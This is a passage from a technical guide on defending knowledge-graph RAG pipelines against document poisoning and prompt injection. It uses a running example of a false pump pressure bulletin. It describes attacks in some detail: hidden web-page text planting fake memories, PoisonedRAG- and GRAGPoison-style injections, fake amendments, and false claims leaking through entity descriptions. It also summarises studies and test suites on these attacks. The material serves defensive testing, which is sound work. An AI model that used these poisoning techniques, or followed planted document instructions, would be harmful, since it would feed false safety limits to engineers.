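FalkorDB's software also skips a document if its content hasn't changed. This saves money, but after improving the extractor's prompt, the team has to delete revision C and load it again for the new prompt to take effect.

Microsoft's *Moving to GraphRAG 1.0* announced an update command that lets users add new material without re-indexing everything. A limited search didn't establish whether current GraphRAG releases can delete a single document. Until a team confirms that its version can, the safe method is to build a new index from the remaining files. This takes more computation, but it also replaces every community report.

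Other tools have similar gaps. LlamaIndex's *Document Management* describes deletion by document identifier for most of the library's indexes, but not for its tree index, which stores summaries of summaries. After a deletion with any of these tools, the team should search all the stored text for "120 psi" and read the results.

### Automatic repair

A pipeline can also look for errors before anyone reports them. In the LLM wiki that Ming and colleagues built, an "Error Book" records each kind of mistake and tries to prevent it from happening again:

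1. After each batch, code looks for structural errors such as broken links. A model compares facts with their sources and checks a sample of related pages for contradictions.
2. The system records the cause of each error, such as assuming that a page exists without checking the index.
3. It turns the cause into a written rule, such as never linking to a page that isn't in the index.
4. It adds all open rules to the prompt for later batches.
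5. It periodically checks the affected pages again and closes the entry if the error has gone.

Code repairs the structural errors after every batch, and a model periodically repairs missing pages, unsupported facts and contradictions. At the end, the two kinds of repair alternate for three rounds, because one repair can introduce another error.

Removing the Error Book lowered F1 on three sets of questions by 3.4 to 4.0 percentage points. The Error Book was therefore useful for answering questions, but the test did not measure how many false facts remained in the wiki. Unsupported facts made up 6% to 13% of the detected errors, and contradictions made up 2% to 7%. The real share of contradictions may be higher because the system checked only a sample of pages.

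The loop would do little about the false bulletin, because the 120 psi claim has a source and so counts as supported. If the system finds 80 psi on one page and 120 psi on another, it still needs a rule for choosing between them. Ming and colleagues leave the handling of outdated facts to future work.

An attacker could also exploit the loop. If a planted document led the model to write a false rule, the system would add that rule to the prompt for every later batch. Nobody appears to have tested this attack, but a person should still approve new rules before the system uses them.

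Another proposal is to score each item for risk before storing it. ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a Forcepoint demonstration in which hidden text on a web page led a travel assistant to remember a fake provider and later recommend it. Forcepoint suggests combining several security signals into a score for each memory, so that the system could reject high-risk memories, quarantine them, ask the user to confirm them or mark them as untrusted. ITPro gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

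For the false bulletin, scoring the claim by its effect would probably work better than scoring it by its wording. A supplier's document that raises a safety limit by 50% deserves review even if it sounds ordinary.

### A guarantee for stored memories

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, calculates a limit on how often a planted memory can succeed. The paper's two-part defence is for agents that save memories across sessions, but both parts could also be applied to claims in a graph.

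The first part uses a secret key to sign each memory when the system writes it. At query time, the system ignores any entry without a valid signature. In tests with invented company policies, this cut the success rate of entries written directly to the database from at least 93% to zero. In an ingestion pipeline, it would stop someone who had broken into the database from adding claims. It wouldn't stop the false bulletin, because the pipeline itself would sign the 120 psi claim.

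The second part deals with planted entries that have valid signatures. The system retrieves 20 candidate entries, draws five at random and has the model answer from them. It does this five times. A judge model labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the system returns an answer with the most common label.

If *t* of the *m* candidates are planted and the system draws *k*, the chance that a sample contains at least one planted entry is

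*p* = 1 − C(*m* − *t*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With one planted entry among 20, *p* is 25%. Sharma assumes the worst case, in which every such sample produces a malicious answer. The attack then needs at least three contaminated samples out of five, which has a probability of 10.4%.

| Planted entries among 20 | Chance that a sample contains one | Limit on attack success | Candidates needed for a limit of 10% |
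|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 10.4% | 21 |
| 2 | 45% | 40.2% | 39 |
| 3 | 60% | 68.4% | 57 |

With one planted entry among 20, the attack succeeded in 8.0% of 450 trials. When an attacker had to use ordinary conversation to get the agent to write the false memory, the defence cut the success rate from 65.3% to 5.3%. Protection is much weaker in a small store, where the attack succeeded 37.8% of the time with one planted entry and 10 genuine ones, and 92.7% of the time with three planted entries.

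The guarantee holds only if the key stays secret, every write goes through the signing service, and the team knows the largest number of planted entries that could be among the candidates. A supplier who repeats 120 psi in three documents raises the limit from 10.4% to 68.4%.

The judge is a bigger problem for engineering data because each of Sharma's scenarios specifies the correct and malicious answers in advance, and nobody can do that for a disputed pump limit. Counting identical answers instead works poorly. In one test of 15 scenarios, 93.3% of attacks succeeded with this method, against 13.3% when the system counted labels for the same answers. The malicious answers were worded more alike than the harmless ones. For a pressure limit, code could instead group the answers by number and unit.

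The calculation also assumes that a malicious answer needs a majority, but the published procedure returns the most common of three labels. With five answers, two could be malicious, two correct and one neither, which is a tie. A team should require at least three matching answers and otherwise return no answer.

Even then, the guarantee limits false answers but does not make correct ones likely. If revision C is the only one of the 20 candidates that gives the true limit, it also appears in only 25% of the samples, so the system will often find no answer. Sharma reports that accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 85%, and that each question needs 10 model calls instead of one.

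A simpler defence had a lower attack success rate in the same test (3.8%), but it has no guarantee. It compares an answer based on stored memories with one from the model's own knowledge, and uses the second if they disagree. That would work poorly for P-101, because the model doesn't know its limit. Random sampling is more useful where many independent documents support the same fact. When one controlled document sets the value, looking up that document's claim takes less computation and is more reliable than taking a vote.

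## What a trial on UK building regulations found

The closest published experiment to the P-101 case is *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a thesis Yingyan He released in November 2026. It tests four attacks and three layers of defence on one knowledge graph of building regulations, where a wrong number can lead to a fire escape that is too narrow.

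### The graph, the questions and the scoring

Yingyan He loaded LightRAG with the merged Approved Documents, which are the government's guidance on meeting the building regulations, and the official manual to those regulations. The software split the two documents into 850 chunks, and a DeepSeek model extracted 12,113 entities and 22,751 relations. A DeepSeek model also wrote the answers.

The test has 150 questions. Most ask for numbers, and 93 concern life safety. One asks for the minimum widths of three kinds of escape stair. An answer counts as correct only if it gives every required value.

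An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's value, contained none of the required values and wasn't a refusal. The system answered each question three times, and the headline counts include a question if the attack succeeded at least twice. This standard is much stricter than the one Liang and colleagues used for their graph attack, which counted any wrong answer as a success.

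Yingyan He pre-registered the thesis's predictions, statistical tests and pass marks on 4 October 2026, before the first attack, and recorded later changes as dated amendments. The author hashed the pre-registration document but names no outside registry, so readers have to trust the stated date.

### Four attacks

In each attack, the attacker could add documents but couldn't change existing ones.

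- **The text attack** uses PoisonedRAG's method, with the false value written in the style of a regulation.
- **The graph attack** adapts GRAGPoison. It picks something that appears in two parts of the regulations, such as hot water, and adds a false relation about where a rule applies.
- **The false amendment** announces that a 2026 booklet has changed a value.
- **The adaptive attack** has three versions, each written to get past one layer of the defence.

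With five planted passages per question, the text attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions and the graph attack on 22. Yingyan He had predicted that the graph attack would succeed more often. Only the text attack succeeded on 20 questions, and only the graph attack succeeded on 9. If the two were equally effective, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the difference is suggestive but not conclusive.

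The trial is also weak evidence that graphs resist poisoning. To keep the comparison simple, the graph attack did not present its false rule as newer than the real one, and Liang and colleagues had found that leaving out the date made GRAGPoison noticeably weaker. Strict scoring also leaves out much of the damage. The correct value was missing from about half of the answers under the graph attack and about 61% under the text attack.

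The text attack succeeded more often with repetition, even though the search already found the planted text every time with a single passage. Going from one passage to five raised the success rate from 16% to 22% in one group of 75 questions and from 11% to 27% in a second group of 75. The planted passages' share of cited references rose from about 22% to 42%. A supplier could therefore gain from repeating the false 120 psi limit in several documents, even if the first bulletin is already easy to find.

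### False amendments that scored as correct

Yingyan He tried the false amendment on only three rules, using the main graph and a larger one built from 70 documents. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said it had replaced the real one.

None of these answers counted as a successful attack. Because they still contained true values, 10 were scored as correct and 8 as partly correct. A typical answer gave the real stair width of 800 mm as the old figure and 900 mm as the new figure under the 2026 amendment.

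The same thing could easily happen with P-101. An answer such as "Revision C gave 80 psi, but the latest bulletin raises the limit to 120 psi" contains the correct number, 80, but would lead an engineer to use 120. A test has to check both whether the correct number appears and which value the answer presents as current.

The system also confused versions without an attack. On each of two larger graphs, it presented a rule that had not yet taken effect as current when answering one of five test questions. These counts are too small to estimate a rate from, but they show that the revision D problem, where the system presents a future limit as the current one, can happen in practice.

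### Wrong answers that sound certain

Poisoning cut accuracy by 21.6 percentage points across all 150 questions, about half of which the attack targeted. The share of answers worded assertively, with terms such as "must" or "shall" and no hedge, fell by only 4.3 points. An engineer therefore can't tell from an answer's tone whether to check it.

The model's confidence ratings didn't help either. In a later run with the text attack, Yingyan He had the model rate its confidence from 1 to 5. On the questions under attack, only 12% of the 134 answers with the top rating were correct. The high ratings made sense, since the planted passages did support the model's answers.

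### Three layers of defence in eight combinations

The defence has three layers that can be switched on separately:

- **The retrieval filter** ranks the chunks that a search finds. It rewards chunks whose file is in the manifest with a matching hash. It penalises chunks that it can't trace to the manifest, and chunks that look unusual.
- **The graph check** compares numbers in the graph's relations with a table of 145 approved values, and removes relations that contradict the table.
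- **The answer check** uses a small model to compare each sentence of an answer with the cited sources. If the model can't confirm a sentence, the user gets advice to consult the original document instead. This counts as a refusal.

Yingyan He tested every combination against the graph attack, using 72 questions that the attack targeted and 78 clean ones. In this table, a refusal counts as a wrong answer.

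| Layers switched on | Attack success | Attacked questions refused | Attacked questions correct | Clean questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Retrieval filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Retrieval filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Retrieval filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
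| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | 23.1% |

(The last figure for clean questions is calculated from the thesis's range for the graph check's effects.)

The pre-registered pass mark was an attack success rate of at most 7.9%, half the rate without a defence. Six of the seven defended combinations passed. The four with the answer check passed mainly by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and their accuracy on clean questions fell by 58 to 74 percentage points.

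In this test, the answer check refused answers because it couldn't confirm a sentence, and it never found a contradiction. LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages, so the check compared each sentence with many unrelated chunks. A version that receives the exact supporting passage might work much better, so the result is a good reason to reject this answer check but not answer checks in general.

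The graph check had no measurable effect. Its table covered only about half of the questions, and the check left the planted chunks in the prompt. The attack also included false claims about where a rule applies, which a table of numbers can't detect. For P-101, checking against such a table would flag a limit of 120 psi but not a statement that the 80 psi limit applies only to older pumps.

The retrieval filter was clearly the best layer. It doubled accuracy on the questions under attack without refusing any. But like any hash check, it doesn't verify that the contents of an approved document are true.

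The layers' benefits don't add up. The filter raises accuracy on attacked questions by 43.5 points when used alone, but by only 14.8 points when the answer check is also on. The interaction between them is the difference:

(19.4 − 4.6) − (85.6 − 42.1) = −28.7 points.

The answer check withholds many of the correct answers that the filter makes possible. A team that tests each layer separately would miss this, so it should also test the combination it plans to use.

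### What filtering costs

Yingyan He also tested the retrieval filter on a graph with no planted documents. In one version, measured accuracy didn't change, but the statistical test couldn't rule out a true loss of up to 4.64 points, just inside the pre-registered limit of 5.

Another version lost 32 points. The two versions differed in how they looked for unusual chunks, which involves comparing results from different search methods. The manifest score can't explain the loss, because every chunk from an approved file gets the same score. Checking the manifest therefore loses little good evidence, while penalising unusual chunks can remove a lot of it. A team could start with the manifest check alone and add the penalty only if it helps on its own documents.

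### Why three numbers belong together

A single number can be misleading, as an invented example shows. A team asks its pump graph 100 questions that an attack targets and 100 clean ones. Defence A refuses to answer whenever its confidence is low, while defence B filters documents.

| Result | No defence | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked: gives the attacker's value | 20 | 0 | 3 |
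| Attacked: gives another wrong answer | 30 | 2 | 12 |
| Attacked: refuses | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Attacked: correct | 50 | 18 | 85 |
| Clean: correct | 90 | 25 | 90 |

Across all 200 questions, defence B gives 175 correct answers and defence A gives 43. Defence A has the lower attack success rate, 0% against 3%. It also has the higher accuracy if the team ignores refusals, with 18 of its 20 remaining answers correct (90%), against 85 of 100 for defence B.

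The difference is greater in normal use, where attacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 questions are under attack. Defence A would prevent three more of the attacker's values from reaching engineers than defence B, but it would also lose about 6,500 more correct answers.

If the false bulletin is the only document about a pump, refusing to answer is the best result, because the engineer will then look for a better source. But refusals on clean questions make a system useless. A report should therefore give the attack success rate, the refusal rate and the accuracy on clean questions together, and count refusals as wrong when calculating accuracy.

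Two studies of ordinary RAG support this. In *Prevented is Not Protected*, Dahal and Xiong (2026) ran each question with and without planted text, and with and without a defence. In one test, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 responses but made it appear in 20 others. An attack success rate that counts only the prevented cases would leave out those the defence caused.

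Even that result depends on how the responses were scored. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 responses in which the attacker's answer had newly appeared and found that only 6 endorsed it. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. A simple text search therefore overstated the harm, while the building trial's search for correct values missed the harm from false amendments. In both cases, people need to read a sample of the answers.

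Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, counted refusals separately from wrong answers other than the attacker's. When two models had to read planted and genuine passages together, each gave the attacker's answer about 21% of the time. One model refused 36% of the questions and gave other wrong answers to 24%. The second refused 20% and gave other wrong answers to 41%, partly because a length limit cut off its output. For a pressure limit, the second model's results are worse, since an engineer can act on a wrong number but not on a refusal. Other wrong answers are therefore worth reporting as a fourth number.

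### How planted wording got past the filter

The retrieval filter kept every planted chunk out of the answering model's prompt, but five of the 216 answers to attacked questions still counted as successful attacks. None of the 450 answers from the graph with no planted documents did. The false claims must have reached the model in some other way.

Yingyan He recorded the full prompt three times for each of two such questions. In all six prompts, the false claim appeared in descriptions of the graph's entities or relations, not in text chunks.

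The same failure could happen with P-101:

1. LightRAG ingests the false bulletin, and the model writes the 120 psi limit into the pump's description.
2. An engineer asks for the pump's limit. The filter sees that the bulletin isn't in the manifest and removes its chunks.
3. LightRAG also adds the pump's description to the prompt. The filter doesn't inspect descriptions, and this one doesn't record which document each statement came from.
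4. The answering model reads 120 psi.

Yingyan He wrote 20 questions that depended on a genuine amendment. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 when it was in both the graph and the manifest, and 17 when it was in the graph but not the manifest. In the last case, the filter had removed the amendment's chunks, but its distinctive wording still reached the prompt through descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions where this could be checked.

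The filter appeared to have no drawback partly because it still let the amendment's descriptions through. If it had blocked them too, the answers that relied on them would probably have been lost until someone approved the amendment. The trial doesn't measure this loss, which is the real drawback of strict admission.

The best fix is to check the manifest before extraction, as in the admission procedure for new sources, so that an unapproved document never affects a description. Yingyan He also recommends this. The check doesn't help if the team approves a document and later finds it to be false, so descriptions still need provenance for each statement.

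*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes applying a lowest-trust rule, like the one for AI-written notes, to each claim in a merged text. A pump graph would have to apply the rule so that the approved 80 psi limit doesn't lose its authority when someone repeats it in a ticket.

Recording where wording came from may still not be enough. *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026) points out that anyone who can write to a graph memory can attach relations to someone else's entries and so change what the software selects. The false bulletin could, for example, add links that make revision B rank higher in a search. The answer would then quote a genuine manual and contain none of the bulletin's words.

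### How far the results apply

The largest gap in the trial is that it tested the defence only against the graph attack. Yingyan He had also planned to test it against the text attack, which was more successful, but didn't. The retrieval filter would probably still remove the planted chunks, since they wouldn't be in the manifest. How much false text would get through in descriptions is unknown.

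The adaptive attack is also a weak test. Even without a defence, none of its versions did better than the ordinary graph attack. They were written once and not revised after failed attempts, unlike the attacks that Nasr and colleagues used to break published defences. None was designed to reach the model through descriptions, because Yingyan He discovered that route only after running the main tests. An attacker who used that route might succeed on many more than five answers in 216.

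Small differences between the combinations mean little. Restarting the system changed the results for 8 of 72 questions, so attack success rates of 1.9% and 2.3% are effectively the same. The large differences are more reliable because they appeared again in two later runs, after Yingyan He had corrected errors in the defence software.

One person wrote the questions, built the attacks and analysed the results. Yingyan He acknowledges that the questions may favour clearly stated rules. A language model from another company agreed with the scoring on 50 of 58 explanatory answers, which is reassuring about those answers, but this check didn't cover the numerical ones.

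The trial also covers only one graph system, one model provider and one country's regulations, in English. The main graph came from two carefully edited official documents, and nobody has run the attack and defence tests on the larger graphs. An engineering collection with scanned data sheets, tickets and several revisions of each manual would be much messier, so the percentages are not reliable estimates for a pump graph. The route through descriptions is more likely to carry over because it comes from how LightRAG builds its prompts, and a team can check its own prompts for it.

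The public release includes the questions and code but withholds the planted passages, a sensible precaution because they contain false fire-safety rules. Another team can repeat the method with its own planted text, but it can't rerun the original attacks unless the author shares the passages.

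## Building an ingestion regression suite

An ingestion regression suite is a fixed set of test documents with expected results. A team reruns it whenever any part of the pipeline changes, because a change that improves one step can break another without producing an error message. For example, a new version of the converter might read tables better but drop the footer that holds P-101's 80 psi limit.

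### Choosing the test files

The P-101 files already cover most of what a suite needs.

| Test file | Correct result |
|---|---|
| Revision C, with the limit in the footer | 80 psi, current |
| Data sheet with pump names and limits in two columns | Each pump has its own limit |
| Spreadsheet that stores 552,000 but shows 552 kPa | 552 kPa |
| Superseded revision B | 100 psi, historical only |
| Revision D, in force from 1 April | 110 psi from 1 April, and 80 psi until then |
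| Software test file, sample configuration, `AGENTS.md` | No equipment values |
| Rejected plan to remove the alarm | The alarm is still there |
| Maintenance steps such as "close the suction valve" | Normal extraction and no alarm |
| Security report that quotes the hidden line | No pressure value |
| Bulletin with the hidden line | Held, or no value from that line |
| Bulletin that falsely states 120 psi | The supplier's claim only, and 80 psi stays current |

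An engineer should write the expected claims from the displayed page before seeing the pipeline's output. Approving that output as the expected result is quicker, but if the converter already drops footers, the expected claims will omit any limit stated in a footer, and the test will pass despite the omission.

When a wrong value reaches the graph, the team should also add to the suite the smallest file that reproduces the error, with any confidential details replaced. The file should fail on the pipeline version that made the error. If it passes, the team has removed whatever caused the error from the file.

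Each false value should appear in only one file. In the P-101 example, the hidden line and the software test file both contain 800 psi, so finding 800 in the graph wouldn't show which file it came from. In the suite, the hidden line could contain 813 psi and the test file 807 psi. Searches also need to cover converted units, since 813 psi may appear as 56.1 bar.

### Giving each hostile file a clean twin

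A clean twin is a copy of a hostile file without the attack. If ingestion extracts a claim from the twin but misses it in the hostile file, the attack is the likely cause. Li made a clean twin for every hostile file.

One twin may not be enough, so the suite can also include a harmlessly altered copy, as in the PDF tests by Thienpreecha and Subramanian. In the supplier's bulletin, the change could be a hidden job number from the printer. A guard that holds only the two altered copies is reacting to hidden text, which may be acceptable. If it also holds the original, it is probably reacting to something ordinary, such as the supplier's template.

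Thienpreecha and Subramanian compare this design to metamorphic testing, in which a tester changes an input in a known way and checks how the output changes. The team doesn't have to list every correct claim in advance. The graph built from the hostile bulletin should match the one built from its twin, apart from the file's hash and review record. The comparison can reveal a suppressed warning even when the warning contains no numbers. Extraction varies between runs, so the team should compare claims that consistently appear in the twin's graph.

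The false update's twin should be a genuine revision notice that has almost the same wording but is listed in the document-control register. Only the genuine notice should change the limit. A pipeline that rejects both would look secure in a suite containing only attacks, but it would keep outdated limits in use.

Someone also has to confirm that each trap works. Thienpreecha and Subramanian accepted a pair only if raw extraction found their marker in the attacked file and not in the clean one. They ran at least two extraction tools and checked a page image to confirm that the text was hidden. Repeating these checks after any edit is worthwhile because re-saving a Word file can remove the trap.

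### Tracing leaks with marker strings

The marker strings that Li used to test converters can also trace leaks through a whole pipeline. The tester puts each marker in exactly one place, such as a footer, a speaker note or a hidden row. Li also extracted all the raw text from each file to confirm that the markers were there, so any marker missing from a converter's output had been lost in conversion.

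For a knowledge graph, the search should also cover claims, descriptions, community reports, saved answers and logs. If a marker from a hidden row appears in P-101's description but in no claim, the team knows to close the path through descriptions. In the UK building trial, a similar search showed that text from filtered documents was still reaching the model through descriptions. As a control, Yingyan He also searched 48 prompts from a graph without the document and found none of its distinctive wording, which made it less likely that the wording had come from somewhere else.

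Models paraphrase, so a marker can disappear while the false fact remains. This is another reason to use unusual numbers, which models are more likely to keep. Markers can also make detection too easy, as the telltale phrases did in Thienpreecha and Subramanian's tests, so a team should put markers in the clean twins too and change the markers from time to time.

### What to check at each stage

| Stage | Exact check |
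|---|---|
| Admission | A bulletin that isn't in the manifest stays in quarantine, and the extractor never receives it |
| Converted text | "80 psi" appears in the same chunk as "P-101", and no hidden marker appears |
| Label | Revision B is a manual, superseded by revision C |
| New claims | P-101 has exactly one current maximum pressure, 80 psi |
| Evidence span | The quoted words are in the visible text, on the right page, and contain "80 psi" |
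| Existing claims | Every claim that the file isn't allowed to change is the same as before |
| Other writes | There are no unexpected pages, relations, rules, tool calls or web requests |
| Withdrawal | After the team removes the bulletin, no text contains its number or marker |

To check the existing claims, code can export the whole graph before and after ingesting each file, sort both lists and compare them. This catches a bulletin about P-101 that changes claims about P-205, which a test that checks only P-101 would miss.

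Tests that check only the final graph can miss a failed protection. Suppose the extractor follows the hidden line and outputs 813 psi, but the trust rules keep the controlled value of 80 psi. The graph is correct even though only one of the two protections worked. A later change to the trust rules could let 813 psi into the graph.

An early guard can also block hostile text before it reaches the later guards, leaving them untested. When Yingyan He first tested the defence against the adaptive attacks with every layer on, the retrieval filter removed all the planted chunks. The test therefore provided no evidence about the other layers, and a second run was needed with only the answer check on. A suite needs some tests that pass hostile text directly to each guard, and others that run the whole pipeline.

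### Exact checks and model judges

Code should do the checking wherever there is a definite right answer, because it takes little compute and gives the same result every time. But when Yingyan He compared whole answers with the reference answers, none of 4,647 matched, because even correct answers were worded differently. For a pump claim, code should therefore compare the equipment number, property, value, unit and status separately.

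Free text is harder to score. Guo and Wei used pattern checks and a small classifier to detect whether a model had followed a planted instruction, then compared the verdicts with those of human raters. The detector's precision was 0.92 and its recall was 0.89. For every 100 answers it flagged, about 92 had followed the instruction and 8 had not, and it missed about 11 others that had. These errors nearly cancel out in a total, so the detector is good for estimating an attack success rate, but they matter in a release decision, which can depend on a single file. Most of the misses that Guo and Wei examined were answers that obeyed the instruction in different words over several sentences, and most of the false alarms were cautious comments about the instruction.

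A language model can help judge descriptions and community reports, which have no single correct wording. Yingyan He used a dated version of a model as the judge to keep it from changing during the study. The judge gave the same verdict on all 58 answers on a second run, but Yingyan He agreed with it on only 10 of the 14 answers in a blind comparison. A consistent judge can still be wrong, so, as in extraction, its approval should never override a failed exact check.

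### Running on an isolated copy

The regression suite deliberately loads false pressure limits, so it must never connect to the live graph. The test system should have no password for the live database and no web access beyond the model provider. If the pipeline uses a wiki agent, a dummy web server can record any attempt to send data out.

Yingyan He ran each attack on a separate copy of the graph, and a script confirmed that the clean original never changed. Other scripts checked the hashes of the questions, expected values and defence settings. Each run saved its settings, individual results and a summary, which makes a later failure easier to investigate.

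The team should discard the whole copy after the run, since deleting only the test documents could leave their content in merged descriptions.

An empty graph is a poor place to test because some behaviours appear only after an entity has accumulated enough documents. FalkorDB condenses an entity's descriptions only when there are more than five, and LightRAG stops updating heavily documented entities. The test copy of the graph should therefore include a pump with enough documents to trigger both behaviours.

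Loading order matters too, because a faulty "newest wins" rule may fail only when revision B arrives last. The false bulletin and revisions B, C and D can arrive in 24 orders. If the test date and the register stay the same, every order should produce the same current limit.

### What existing tools measure

*raginject* is a free tool for testing whether a RAG system obeys instructions in documents. Its main test set has 52 fixed attack documents, in categories such as fake authority, disguised characters and foreign-language instructions. Its default check searches the answer for a forbidden string. The score is the share of attacks blocked, excluding tests that ended in an error.

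By default, raginject gives each document directly to the answering system as though a search had found it. It can also write the document into the real store, submit a question, check whether the search returned the document, and then delete it. Its documentation recommends using a test store for this, because a crash can leave attack documents behind.

Neither method checks what ends up in a knowledge graph. An attack could change P-101's limit and still count as blocked if the answer to the test question didn't contain the forbidden string. The sample code for writing to a store also inserts plain text directly, bypassing the converter and extractor. To test ingestion, a team would have to write its own connection to the pipeline and its own checks on the stored claims.

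The string search doesn't distinguish between obeying an instruction and quoting it, so a model that refuses but names the forbidden string fails the test. In raginject's own trial, this lowered one model's score by 8 points and didn't affect the scores of two others. An optional model judge can recheck the apparent failures. It would miss an attack that succeeded in different words, because the string search counts that attack as blocked and the judge rechecks only failures.

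A high score may also come from very few tests. In one example in the documentation, the search returned 19 of 52 planted documents, and the model followed the instructions in 11 of them. The score is 8 out of 19, or 0.42, which leaves out the 33 attacks that never reached the model. The report shows these numbers separately. A team should set a minimum number of tests that must run, because otherwise a system that retrieves only one attack and blocks it will get a perfect score.

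The five older models in the trial scored between 0.21 and 0.90 without a defence, and between 0.75 and 1.00 with a defensive prompt. The attacks can succeed, so a pass is more meaningful. But the trial ran each attack only once per set-up and didn't include retrieval, so it is weak evidence of how these models would behave as extractors.

raginject can compare a run with an earlier one and fail a release if the score drops too far. Its documentation warns against a margin much tighter than 0.02, because results vary between runs. One attack is worth 0.019, so a 0.02 margin lets one new failure through. If the team saves a new baseline after every release, it could lose one more test each time without ever failing. The tool lists each newly successful attack by name, and that list is a better basis for decisions about a knowledge graph than the score.

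According to the same documentation, promptfoo can generate poisoned documents, but the user has to load them. The documentation lists garak, PyRIT and Giskard as tools that test for injection but don't plant documents in a store. promptfoo and PyRIT can generate new attacks, whereas raginject keeps its attacks fixed so that runs are comparable. A team can use a generator to find attacks that work, then add them to its fixed suite.

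prompt_risk's *UC1-P1 Extraction* is closer to ingestion. It tests a prompt that turns written insurance claims into ten fields, using six ordinary claims and three with planted instructions. Each test file lists values that the output must contain, and the attack files also list values that it must not contain. All nine passed. The format would suit a pump graph well, but the test files show how easily a check can miss its target:

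- One attack tells the model to record the severity as "minor", but the test forbids only "low". A model that copied the attacker's word would pass unless a separate format check rejected it.
- Another attack asks for the lowest severity, and the test doesn't check the severity estimate at all. In the published output for this file, the model also listed a witness, although the claim mentions none. It still passed.
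- One ordinary test requires a grocery shop's own incident number in the field for a police report. The prompt loosely defines that field as a report number, so the model did what the developers asked, but anyone using the data could reasonably think that police had attended.

The notebook also has no clean versions of the attack documents. It doesn't run the attacks with the warning to ignore instructions removed from the prompt, so it can't show whether the warning made any difference.

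### How many runs are enough?

The prompt_risk notebook shows two runs of each attack file, six in all, without a failure. That is weak evidence, because a system that fails fairly often can pass six times by luck.

If each run has a probability *p* of failing, the chance of no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

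*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

Six runs without a failure give an upper bound of 39%. Sixty runs lower it to 4.9%, and 300 runs to 1.0%. For larger numbers of runs, the bound is approximately 3 divided by the number of runs.

The same formula shows how likely a suite is to catch an occasional fault.

| Share of runs that fail | 5 runs | 22 runs | 60 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 20% | 45% | 95% |
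| 5% | 23% | 68% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 41% | 90% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 30% | 83% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Five runs are therefore more likely to miss a fault that appears in 10% of runs than to catch it. They are still useful for quick checks during development, because a change that breaks something completely shows up in the first run.

Some systems' results vary much more between runs than others'. In Li's tests, most chat assistants either failed all ten trials of an attack or passed all ten, so extra runs added little information. GitHub Copilot CLI, which can choose a different way to open the file each time, failed three out of ten trials of the slide attack. A team can start with ten runs per file and add runs for the files that give mixed results.

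These calculations assume independent runs. LightRAG saves model responses during ingestion, so if a test reuses them, 300 runs may be one result copied 300 times. The team should turn off this caching for repeated tests.

The 1% bound from 300 good runs on the hidden-line bulletin applies only to that bulletin and that version of the pipeline, not to files the team hasn't tried. Testing 60 copies of one manual with different pump numbers also isn't the same as testing 60 different manuals. To estimate how often ordinary manuals fail, the team needs a random sample of them, with one result counted for each. The team can't make a similar estimate for hostile files, because nobody can draw a random sample of future attacks.

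Some common ways of handling unreliable tests make the problem worse. If the team allows two retries and accepts any pass, a fault that appears 10% of the time blocks only one release in 1,000. If the team instead requires every test to pass, and each of 200 tests fails harmlessly 1% of the time, at least one will fail in 87% of runs, and people will soon start ignoring the results. Deciding in advance which failures are serious and which results can vary avoids both problems.

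### When to rerun the suite

| What changed | What to run |
|---|---|
| Converter | All conversion traps, and a comparison of old and new text for the whole collection |
| Extraction model or prompt | Every file, with the most repeats for safety limits and attacks |
| Classifier, labels or link to the register | Every document kind and status |
| Schema or unit rules | Claim and evidence checks, and the new rules on claims already stored |
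| Merge rule or graph software | Different loading orders, conflicts and withdrawals |
| Nothing that the team knows of | A small set every night |

A converter made of ordinary code normally gives the same output each time, so one run is enough. It also makes no calls to a language model, so it is practical for the team to convert every real manual with both versions and review the differences in numbers and units. This is one of the most useful tests because it covers the documents that engineers use.

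The nightly run is meant to detect changes made by people outside the team. Yingyan He built the main graph with a DeepSeek model between 5 and 7 September 2026. On 10 September, the provider began serving a newer model under the same name, so every later test used a different model from the one that built the graph. A team should record the version that the provider reports with each response, and use a dated version where one is available. It should also run the old and new versions side by side, because even a restart changed some results in that trial.

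For ordinary extraction mistakes, a small difference between versions may be chance. If the old and new versions are tested on the same 72 questions and their results differ on only five, the new version would be worse on all five by chance about 3% of the time. If their results differed on only four, it would be worse on all four by chance about 6% of the time.

### Which failures block a release

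Some failures should block a release even if they happen only once:

- An unapproved document changes a controlled value.
- A value from a hostile, superseded or test document becomes current.
- A controlled safety limit disappears.
- The pipeline writes something that the test file had no permission to change.
- A required test doesn't run.

A single failure is enough here because it shows that the pipeline can do something it must never do, even if only rarely.

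Other results can get worse within set limits. A team might accept a small drop in the number of minor details extracted, or a few more false alarms on clean twins, if reviewers can handle the extra work. The team should set these limits from repeated runs of the current version before testing the new one.

It's better to define serious failures by the property they affect than to ask someone to judge each one. Yingyan He rated the safety importance of 150 questions, and a blind second rating matched on only 91 of them. A rule that covers every pressure, temperature and voltage limit leaves much less room for disagreement, especially when a release is late.

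### How the suite itself goes wrong

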